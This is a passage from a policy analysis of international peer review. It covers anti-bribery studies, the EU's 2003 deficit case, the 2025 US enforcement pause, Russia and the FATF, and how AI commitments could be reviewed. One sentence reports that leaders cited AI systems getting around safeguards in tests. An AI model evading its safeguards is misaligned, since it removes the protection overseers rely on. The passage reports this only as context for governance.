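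They divided the foreign firms in the survey at random into two groups. One group saw a list of three innocent ways to speed up the registration of a business, such as hiring a local law firm, and stated how many it had used, but not which. The other group saw the same list with one more item, paying an informal charge. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their average answers is the share of firms that had paid:

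1.882 − 1.629 = 0.253

About 25 per cent of the firms had thus paid a bribe to register. Among firms from Convention countries, the share that paid fell from 30 per cent of those that registered before 2010 to about 22 per cent of those that registered later. Among firms from other countries, mainly Taiwan and Singapore, it rose from 21 to nearly 27 per cent.

After controlling for the firms' sector, size and other characteristics, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery by firms from Convention countries fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to bribery by other firms. Most of this gap arose because the other firms' bribery rose by 14.4 points, while bribery by firms from Convention countries fell by only about 5. The 19.3-point figure measures the effect of the reviews only if bribery by firms from Convention countries would otherwise have risen too. That is plausible, because Vietnam's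 entry into the World Trade Organization in 2007 had created more opportunities for bribery. But the figure is too high if the reviews themselves pushed the other firms to bribe more.

The results also depended on what the firms' home governments did. Jensen and Malesky separated Convention countries that had investigated or punished anyone for bribery abroad in the previous year from those that had not. Firms from the inactive countries bribed about as often as before. Firms from the active ones reduced their bribery by 22.5 points relative to firms from outside the Convention. Jensen and Malesky describe this as a fall from the previous period, but their model implies a fall of about 8 points, because bribery by the outside firms rose by 14.4.

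They attribute the steady level among firms from inactive countries to reputation. The third-round reports describe individual companies' cases in detail, and a company named in one may lose partners or licences in other Convention countries. To test this, they compared firms from Japan and South Korea, which then had almost no enforcement, with firms from Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan is a useful comparison because its dispute with China keeps it out of the Convention and most international organisations, whatever its views on bribery. Bribery by the Japanese and Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to the Taiwanese and Singaporean firms.

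Fear of foreign prosecution could explain the same result. American prosecutors claim wide jurisdiction and often punish foreign companies, so a Korean manager may have worried more about an American fine than about a report criticizing South Korea. Jensen and Malesky have good evidence that something restrained these firms, but weaker evidence that it was reputation alone.

The survey was also limited to one country, and only about a quarter of the foreign firms invited replied. Its question on registration captured only bribes that firms paid directly, not those that a law firm or consultant paid for them. Jensen and Malesky also ran a list experiment on kickbacks for government contracts, which are usually a more serious form of bribery. About 19 per cent of the firms that competed for contracts had paid kickbacks. Firms from Convention countries seemed to pay them less often, but the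 result was not robust, and the researchers could not compare the years before and after 2010.

### Bribes that moved to outsiders

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to explain why firms from outside the Convention began to bribe more. Suppose a company has a chance p of winning a contract worth b, so competing for it is worth p × b on average. When the reviews make some of its rivals stop bribing or leave the market, p rises while b stays the same, so a bribe that was too expensive before may now be worth paying.

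The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, a summary of this research, describes the increase among outsiders as large enough to cancel out the fall among firms from member countries. Chapman and colleagues could not observe bribes shifting between firms, so they tested other predictions of their model with the Vietnamese data. After 2010 the share of new firms and capital from countries that enforced the Convention fell, while the share from non-members and weak enforcers grew. Firms from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide their bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. Part of the apparent fall in bribery in Vietnam may therefore be concealment, because the list experiment did not count bribes that others paid on a firm's behalf.

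Jensen and Malesky offer other possible explanations for the rise among outsiders. Bribery may have been increasing throughout Vietnam, or officials may have demanded more from these firms to make up for lost income. Jensen and Malesky leave open how the Convention affected bribery worldwide.

Crippa and colleagues studied that question using 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They kept only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, because the most diligent governments uncover more cases against their own companies and would look the most corrupt in a simple count. They compared countries that had entered the third round of reviews with countries that had not yet done so or had never joined the Convention.

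Six years after a country entered the third round of review, its companies' bribery had fallen by about one case a year relative to companies elsewhere. This estimated effect is larger than the 0.74 cases a year that reviewed countries averaged before the third round, which is possible because it includes any increase among companies elsewhere. The second round had no discernible effect.

To separate the two movements, the researchers measured how strongly companies compete in each foreign market. In simplified form, the competition that country i faces from country j in a market is

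C = S × M

where S is how similar the two countries' exports are and M is j's share of all exports to that market. Italian companies in the Philippines, for example, face more competition from China than from Germany, because China sells far more there. Adding up C for all countries outside the third round shows how exposed a country's companies are to rivals whose governments the OECD does not review in this way.

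The researchers expected little shifting where such rivals are scarce, so they attributed the fall in the least competitive third of markets to the reviewed countries' companies alone, and any larger effect elsewhere to more bribery by the rivals. The table gives cases per year for each pair of home and host countries. The figures are tiny because most pairs have no known cases.

| Competition from companies outside the third round | Total change in the gap | Fewer bribes by reviewed countries' companies | More bribes by their rivals |
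|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | none |
| Medium | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| High | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |

By these figures, rivals in the most competitive markets added almost twice as many cases as the reviewed companies gave up. But this estimate assumes that reviewed companies cut their bribery by the same amount in every market. If they bribed more in competitive markets to begin with, they may also have cut more there, and the shift to rivals would be smaller than in the table. The data also miss well-hidden bribes. Malesky is an author of all three studies, which share much of their reasoning, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

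Even with these doubts, the 2026 study strengthens the case that the third round changed behaviour beyond Vietnam and weakens the case that reviews reduced bribery overall. Reviewed companies may not lose business from this shift in bribery, since Crippa (2023), a study of foreign investment, found that the Convention changes competition without necessarily harming the companies it regulates. Crippa and colleagues recommend bringing more countries into the Convention and ensuring that all of them enforce it. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join in 2025, according to the OECD.

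### Reputation, domestic allies and learning

A critical review can affect a government's standing abroad, give its critics at home material to use against it, or teach its officials how to do better. The evidence for each effect is uneven.

Reputational pressure works only on governments that care about their reputation. Drago Kos, who then chaired the Working Group on Bribery, said in 2015 that its procedure relies mainly on a country's image, and that governments "not much interested in their image" may not do much. The group's reports can still affect companies from such countries, because foreign partners and regulators read them too. The best evidence for this effect is the steady level of bribery among Japanese and Korean firms, though American prosecutors may also have helped keep it steady.

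**Domestic allies** can turn a report into votes, lawsuits or lobbying. India's politicians saw a better Doing Business ranking as an achievement to show voters. Companies have been important allies of the Convention. After the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, they complained that competitors could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress required the government to seek an agreement with other countries, which led to the Convention. A company that already obeys a rule has a reason to want its rivals held to it, and a public review shows which governments are failing to enforce it.

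The same companies can turn against the rule if contracts shift to rivals outside the agreement that pay bribes, because they then have an argument for relaxing enforcement at home. The US government cited competitiveness when it paused enforcement in 2025. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* attributes the Convention's impact by 2010 to peer pressure combined with advocacy by civil society groups. These groups may be steadier allies than companies because they have no contracts to lose.

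**Learning** is the hardest to detect, because a government that learns from a review may pass the same law as one that gives in to it. The second round of OECD reviews advised countries on applying their laws, yet Crippa and colleagues found no effect on bribery until the third round examined how governments had handled cases. That suggests advice alone did little to change company behavior. It may still have helped prosecutors who were already willing to act, but a count of bribery cases is too crude to show that.

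## When the state that falls behind is powerful

Peer review depends on reviewers being willing to press a lagging state, and they are least willing when that state buys their exports, helps to pay for their organisation or will soon review them. For example, France and Germany escaped the next step under the EU's budget rules in 2003, and Russia has stayed off the FATF's lists since it invaded Ukraine. The Working Group on Bribery responded mildly when the United States paused its foreign bribery law.

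### France and Germany, 2003

The treaty behind the euro limits a country's budget deficit to 3 per cent of GDP, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a timetable for dealing with governments that exceed the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a permanent staff to analyse the figures, and it recommends each step. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, then vote as peers on whether to take it. They can declare a deficit excessive, set the government a deadline for action, find that it has not acted, give it formal notice to take specific measures, and, as a last step, fine it.

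*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's case against Germany to November 2002 and its case against France to April 2003. The ministers gave Germany until 21 May 2003 to act and France until 3 October, according to European Sources Online. On 8 October the Commission acknowledged five French measures but judged them insufficient. The ministers put off their decision until 25 November, and a week before that the Commission found that Germany had failed too. The Commission asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice. It had already softened its demand on France by allowing an extra year, to 2005, to correct the deficit, according to a US diplomatic cable that Scoop published.

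The ministers did not reach the necessary majority. The voting rule excluded only the country under discussion, as the briefing *Voorbereiding eurogroep* explains, so Germany could vote on France and France on Germany. Only euro members could vote on formal notice. By the weights in the briefing, the euro members other than France held 60 votes, and the treaty required two-thirds, or 40. The cable names the euro countries that voted in favour: Belgium, Spain, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece. In that order, they had

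5 + 8 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 30

Germany's 10 votes would have been exactly enough, and so would Italy's. When the ministers turned to Germany, France held the 10 votes.

Instead the ministers adopted their own conclusions. They welcomed the two countries' promise to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings, according to Mondaq (2004). The European Central Bank warned the same day, in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, that these conclusions "carry serious dangers". A Council expert told American diplomats that the decision was firmer than it looked, because suspending the procedure preserved the threat of sanctions (Scoop's *Cablegate*).

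The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled on 13 July 2004. The Court dismissed as inadmissible the complaint that the ministers had failed to act, but it annulled the conclusions in which they suspended the procedures and changed the earlier recommendations (press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The ministers could ignore the Commission's recommendation but could not invent their own rules for resuming the case (Barthelemy 2004, *Court Annuls EU Ministers' Deficit Decision*). Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. The day after the ruling, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on the two countries until the autumn (King 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*).

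France and Germany never paid a fine, and in 2005 governments loosened the Stability and Growth Pact. The EU has one of the strongest international courts, but the Court could only make the ministers follow the procedure. It could not make them vote for the next step. In 2011 the EU changed the rule for euro countries so that a fine proposed by the Commission would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it. A few friendly governments can therefore no longer stop a fine by withholding their votes, although the Commission still has to be willing to propose one.

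### The American pause, 2025

In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, for 180 days. He also ordered new guidelines that would put American interests and competitiveness first, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Justice Department issued the guidelines on 9 June, ending the pause early. They give priority to cases that involve drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, national security or serious misconduct. The priority on harm to American companies gives prosecutors a reason to pursue foreign competitors, which suits a government worried that the law handicaps its own firms.

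Enforcement continued on a smaller scale. In the second half of 2025 two companies resolved investigations, a third faced an indictment, and prosecutors won both cases they took to trial. By October 2026 the department's website listed one corporate enforcement action for that year, against Scoular, which agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials (McBride 2026, *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*). The department also asked courts to dismiss some prominent older cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law in civil cases, had brought no new cases by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's summer edition. Individuals still face prosecution, and a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance firm pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Morrison Foerster 2026, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*).

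The Working Group on Bribery discussed the pause at its March 2025 plenary, a month after the order. It heard an oral update from the United States and concerns from other parties, and asked the United States to report again in June (OECD). At the same meeting it took stronger steps against Norway, Spain and Denmark, none of which had suspended enforcement of its law.

Timing explains part of the difference. The order was only weeks old, the law was still in force, and the United States had not missed a deadline. But the Group had sent a high-level mission to Peru over proposals that politicians there were still debating, so its own rules did not require it to wait. The Group may also have hesitated because it relies heavily on American prosecutors to punish foreign companies. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause, staff cuts and reversed sanctions have weakened American enforcement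 and leadership against corruption.

### Russia, 2023 to 2026

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It said Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles and violated the members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect. Russia still has to meet the FATF's standards and pay its dues, and it keeps its seat in its regional body, the Eurasian Group (FATF 2023).

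Ukraine had been asking the FATF since April 2022 to go further and put Russia on its black list (Vinokurov 2024). Russia responded by pressuring its trading partners. It threatened to upset defence and energy deals with India unless India helped to block a listing, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained (The Japan Times 2023). Russia said the projects at risk included arms exports, the oil company Rosneft's cooperation with an Indian refiner, and work at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant (The Wire 2023). It also approached more than half a dozen other governments, including Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates (Nardelli 2023).

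In October 2024 the members again failed to reach a consensus on blacklisting Russia. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa did not support the listing, and Brazil also opposed it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *FATF doesn't add Russia to blacklist, as several countries oppose* (2024), which cites Reuters. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called the FATF "fractured in matters of geopolitics" (RUSI's *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist*, 2024).

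We can't tell how much the threats mattered, since China, India and South Africa had already declined to impose sanctions on Russia. A government could also object on principle that the lists are meant for countries with weak controls on illicit money, and that the war that prompted the suspension is a different offence. But in February 2024 the FATF noted risks that fall within its remit, such as Russia's growing financial ties with countries under countermeasures (FATF 2024).

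The EU then listed Russia as a high-risk country on its own because the FATF had not, according to Ukrinform's *EU to blacklist Russia for money laundering*, and the listing took effect in January 2026. The EU's reasons were the kind the FATF uses, including doubts about the independence of Russia's financial intelligence unit and gaps in data on who owns companies. The unit called the decision politicised and complained that the EU had prepared it without Russian participation (RTVI's *Россию внесли в «черный список» ЕС по отмыванию денег*). The EU's list binds European banks, but not the Chinese and Indian ones that handle much of Russia's remaining trade.

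At the end of October 2026, Russia was still suspended from FATF and on neither of its lists. Russia's financial intelligence unit maintains that the suspension places no restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad (Vesti.ru's *FATF*). The claim is self-serving but plausible, because suspension, unlike listing, changes nothing in banks' screening software.

### Why the reviewers held back

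Peers were unusually tempted to trade favours in 2003, because France and Germany came before the same meeting on the same charge. The following year the ministers were similarly lenient towards Italy, whose votes could also have tipped the result, and declined to give it the early warning that the Commission had recommended. A review body can reduce this risk by hearing similar cases months apart, or by barring any state in the procedure from voting on another.

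Consensus rules protect an accused state that has allies. The Working Group's "consensus minus one" removes the accused state's veto but not its allies' vetoes. Russia's suspension from the FATF similarly kept it out of decisions without ending its protection, because it could still put pressure on voting members and needed to persuade only a few of them to block a listing. Members could agree to suspend Russia with little harm to their own economies, whereas listing it would have disrupted their banks' business with it.

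A powerful state can also withdraw or refuse to take part. The United States announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2025, when it was the largest contributor, and stayed away from its own Universal Periodic Review that November. Peer review bodies have little money to spare. At the March 2025 plenary of the Working Group, France announced a voluntary contribution to the work programme, and Canada and Britain asked how to fund the chair's travel. A body this short of money has to weigh any criticism of a large contributor against the risk of losing its funding.

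Market enforcement would not make up for this weakness. Foreign banks can stop doing business with a small country at little cost, but no large bank could stop dealing in dollars, even if the FATF listed the United States.

### Large states that changed their laws

Powerful states sometimes change their laws after a critical review. In 2008 the Working Group publicly rebuked Britain for its outdated bribery laws, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest technical rating for the transparency of company ownership. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025. In March 2025 Australia told the Working Group that it had made failing to prevent foreign bribery an offence for companies and had extended its money laundering rules to more high-risk sectors.

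These reforms had domestic supporters too. British prosecutors had struggled with the old law, and American police wanted to know who was behind shell companies. The reviews probably helped people who already wanted the change, though how much they added is hard to say. The American example suggests that a reform can last only as long as its domestic support.

The United States still submits to the FATF's reviews. In October 2026 its plenary adopted a new evaluation of the country, for publication in December (The Tribune). A government that denounces international regulation may therefore accept peer review if it helped to write the standard and gains from others' compliance. The three failures all came later in the process, when peers had to penalize a state or at least threaten to. Powerful states seem to tolerate reports and recommendations much better than penalties.

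### The United States and China on AI oversight

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist plan for controlling AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called the same day for a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

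Trump's government is more open to bilateral talks. Three days after the UN speech, he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

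The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for an hour and also discussed trade, energy and Iran. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Press accounts describe this as an understanding between the two leaders, not the result of a formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

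China, by contrast, promotes a global body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026) but no G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *Waico*). The number of signatories has since risen to 38. China has invited the European Commission and the United States to join (Zerkalo.az, *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*; UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

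The organization is meant for cooperation rather than supervision. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists its aims as helping members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training. The Chinese foreign ministry also stresses digital sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI to suit its own conditions (Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*, 2026). A government could cite these principles to refuse foreign examiners, much as the United States could cite its objection to global regulation.

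The United States and China accept talks and warnings about accidents, but neither has offered to let other states judge its AI laws, and there are international AI declarations that neither has signed. Other countries could review one another without them, but most developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, so such a review would miss the regulators that matter most. The two governments' planned exchange on testing models before release is the closest they have come to a subject that peers could examine. To turn it into a review, they would first have to write down which tests each government expects its developers to run, and by when.

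## Which AI commitments a peer review could examine

Peer reviewers can hold a state only to something it has promised. They first need to know which state or company owes an AI commitment, because a peer review examines governments. FATF assessors, for example, interview banks but rate the country. The commitment must also say exactly what the state has to do and by when, so that reviewers have a standard to apply. Finally, an outsider must be able to see whether the state did it, or reviewers could never decide whether it had complied.

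| Commitment | Who owes it? | State or company? | What exactly? | By when? | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | State | Identify shared risks and develop national policies on them | No date | No, because almost any policy would do |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | The companies that signed | Company | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and keep to it | The framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 | The framework, yes; whether the company keeps to it, only partly |
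| Reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process | Companies that choose to take part | Company | Answer an OECD questionnaire about how they manage risks | No binding date | The answers, yes; whether they are true, no |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | State | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | From the day it binds the state; first report within two years | Partly, through the reports |
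| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Unclear, because the signatories address companies and all UN members | Both | Testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards, shared incident reports | No date | Not until governments agree on the standards |

### What governments have promised

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists 28 countries and the EU as signatories. They agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies on them, while accepting that approaches would differ between countries. A government could arguably meet this commitment by publishing a strategy paper or by passing a strict law, so examiners could describe either policy but could not find that the government had failed to comply.

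The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to passing the test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 and needed five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to take effect. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all states bound by the convention, within two years of joining and periodically after that. A state that has signed but not ratified does not have to report.

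The convention therefore has states with obligations, a reporting date and a body to receive the reports. The Council of Europe also has experience organising reviews through GRECO and MONEYVAL. But the convention covers AI in general. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in it about loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction, the two risks they regard as specific to advanced general-purpose models. Eight of the jurisdictions they studied had negotiated or signed it, and none took on a duty aimed at such models by doing so. Examiners could criticise a party whose welfare office used a discriminatory algorithm, but they would have little basis for criticising one that left a frontier developer unsupervised.

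Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations on the convention, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part. A review under the convention could face the same complaint that many countries make about the FATF, which is that others wrote the rules.

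### What companies have promised

The Seoul commitments, which leading AI developers made at the next summit in May 2024, are more precise than anything governments have signed on frontier AI. The companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they will assess severe risks, at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and what they will do if they cannot keep it below that point. They agreed to do this by the Paris summit in February 2025, so anyone could check then whether a company had published its framework.

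However, no government had promised anything about it, so if a developer missed the date, its home state had broken no commitment and other states had nothing to raise. Each company also writes its own framework, and so sets the standard by which outsiders would judge it.

Six American technology companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could give outsiders better evidence than a company's own statement. But the accord has the same weakness, because it is voluntary and other governments have no standing to ask whether the companies kept to it.

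The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers. Schwab and colleagues credit it as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by what AI systems can do instead of where people use them. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire based on the code. This self-reporting is weaker than the kind the Montreal Protocol requires, because it is voluntary. The answers could still help a peer review, since examiners visiting a regulator could ask whether it has read the answers from its country's companies and checked any of them.

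### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The text opens with the benefits of AI and then warns of serious risks to safety and security. The signatories refer to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests.

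Press reports count the signatories differently. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and presumably because the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, does not represent a country. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the other signatories. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, though it remains open.

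CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* sets out the signatories' three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories did not define the thresholds, and the Call is not binding.

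The first demand shows why it matters who owes a commitment. A company can test its models voluntarily, but only a government can make testing mandatory. The leaders asked companies for testing that their own governments could have promised to require, and most of those governments had not done so. As of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to undergo evaluation anywhere in their sample outside the EU, whose AI Act contains one. Their sample includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders all signed the Call less than eight weeks later. In South Africa they found no rule, guidance or strategy on general-purpose AI, because the government had withdrawn its draft policy in April.

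A peer review could have criticized South Africa for this gap if the leaders had set a date. Without a date, South Africa is not late, and its president can truthfully say that the country supports mandatory testing.

### A trial evaluation of laws

Two research teams have already compared national AI rules against fixed criteria. Their work is the closest thing so far to a trial of the first stage of a peer review, in which examiners check whether a country has enacted the relevant laws.

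Schwab and colleagues studied 19 countries and territories and the EU. None hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models that foreign companies build. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill only if it defined general-purpose AI or one of its types, such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. This left 101 texts.

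They then looked for provisions in four areas, each with its own test:

- **Risk assessment** counts if the risk could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disrupt a whole sector.
- **Evaluation and verification** counts if the text says who must check and what they must check. A duty to hold an audit every year fails if nobody says what the auditor should examine.
- **Prohibitions** count whether they ban a capability, a use or a harmful result, and the researchers recorded whether anyone monitors for breaches.
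- **Incident reporting** counts if someone must notify an authority after serious harm, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure.

When a complete search found no rule and an outside expert knew of none, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence. This would be useful in a peer review, because a blank could otherwise mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked.

A country's score in each area depends on its most legally forceful text, with binding law in the top tier and drafts in the bottom one. A separate mark shows whether that text covers the whole economy or only one sector. Brazil scores in the top tier for risk assessment, with its coverage marked as sectoral, because two bodies have issued binding rules. The national council that oversees the judiciary requires courts to assess their own use of AI, and the electoral court regulates those who distribute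 synthetic campaign material. Neither rule applies to AI developers. A Brazilian bill that would impose duties on AI providers across the economy does not affect the score because parliament has not passed it. Japan's guidance covers the whole economy but is not binding, so Japan scores lower on legal force.

The two marks together describe Brazil fairly, but a reader who looked only at the tier would think Brazil was well ahead of Japan. The FATF avoids this problem by rating whether a country's law meets a Recommendation, not just whether the law is binding.

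Sixteen jurisdictions in the sample had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority, so a regulator might never see the analysis. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found.

The researchers acknowledge that they coded what the texts require, not whether companies file reports or authorities respond. They recorded a regulator's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. They excluded defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. They also built their criteria partly from the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's high score. Any peer review based on one state's law would favour that state in the same way.

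### A trial evaluation that includes practice

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published its comparison in November 2026. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The comparison covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues also studied 13 of them.

Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public sources. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They set conditions for each tier and gave each country the highest tier whose conditions it met, rather than adding up points.

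The indicator for incident reporting has six questions:

1. Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
2. Does the law require anyone to report them?
3. Does reporting cover near misses, in which no harm occurred?
4. Do formal arrangements exist for sharing the information with other institutions or the public?
5. Has an authority published a record, since 2024, of handling a specific incident?
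6. Has an official body responded to an incident in the country that appears in a public database?

Tier A requires a yes to questions 1, 2 and 5. Tier S also requires a yes to question 4 and to either 3 or 6. Tier B requires a yes to any one of questions 1, 2 and 4. A country that has a strict reporting law and a working channel but has never published a case gets a B, the same as a country that has only set up a web form. If the first country publishes a single case, it moves up to A. Only six of the 24 countries reached A or S.

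Question 5 takes this comparison beyond the text of the law, since a government cannot pass it by legislating. But one published case is weak evidence of whether a regulator does its job. A country that has had no serious incidents, or that handles them confidentially, cannot get an A, however good its system is. The FATF's method of judging results against a country's risks would avoid this problem, but it requires a visit to the country.

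Some of the tiers also mix what a government does with what its companies do. On the indicator for safety testing, a country reaches tier A if its institutions have published the results of adversarial tests on specific models and of tests on complete AI systems or agents. A company's safety report can serve as evidence, so a country with a large AI developer could earn an A without any law on testing. This is reasonable for measuring how well a country is prepared, which was the aim, but a peer review would have to leave such evidence out or count it separately.

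Two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements (tier S or A) for setting AI standards, but only five had them for controlling the deployment of risky systems. Countries did best at building institutions and worst at assigning responsibility and governing supply chains. As in the FATF's evaluations, setting up rules and offices was easier than using them.

The researchers warn that a "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government with a poor website may score too low. They say their results are not a ranking. Their contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, some of whose published safety work could count as evidence about China. The researchers say they verified the judgements themselves, but another government would be unlikely to accept such a score without a right to reply.

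### What the two trials leave out

Schwab and colleagues required actual harm, so they ignored a duty to report near misses, while the World Internet Conference counted it in a country's favour. A government with such a duty could look negligent in one study and careful in the other. Peers would have to settle such definitions in the standard before scoring began.

Neither team measured countries against commitments they had made. The teams chose the criteria themselves, so a country can score badly without breaking a commitment. This is the main difference between these studies and a mutual evaluation, and better research cannot remove it.

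The two AI studies show that reviewing legal texts takes little work. Five researchers, with AI tools to help extract the provisions, covered 20 jurisdictions in less than two months. A mutual evaluation takes far more work, much of it on questions that neither study could answer, such as whether a regulator has enough staff to use its powers. A group of states could therefore begin by reviewing documents from all its members, and save its few specialists for visits to the countries where the documents leave the most doubt.

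### Wording that a review could use

None of the commitments in the table works as a basis for reviewing how states govern frontier AI, but the reasons differ. The new wording below would fix each one. The dates and time limits are only examples.

| Commitment | Fault | Wording that peers could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Any policy satisfies it | By 31 December 2028, each party will have a law in force that requires developers to test frontier models for the dangers in the annex before release. |
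| Seoul commitments, Hiroshima reporting | No state owes anything | By the same date, each party will require every company that offers a frontier model on its market to publish its safety framework and report each year on whether it kept to it. |
| Council of Europe convention | No duty specific to frontier AI | In a protocol: each party will report how many frontier models its regulator examined, what it found and what the developers changed. |
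| Call for Control | No date, and companies owe the main duty | Each party will send reports of serious AI incidents to the other parties within 15 days of learning of them, and will publish the number every year. |

Examiners need a definition of "frontier model" that leads them all to the same list of models. Of the 17 jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found a definition of general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a measurable threshold and a power to designate particular models. Thresholds can also differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whereas a Californian law of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ would meet only the EU's.

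A fixed number will also become outdated as developers find cheaper ways to train capable models. The World Internet Conference avoided one for this reason and defined frontier AI by its capabilities, but two examiners could disagree about which models that definition covers. As a workable compromise, the parties could review the number every year and add particular models by vote.

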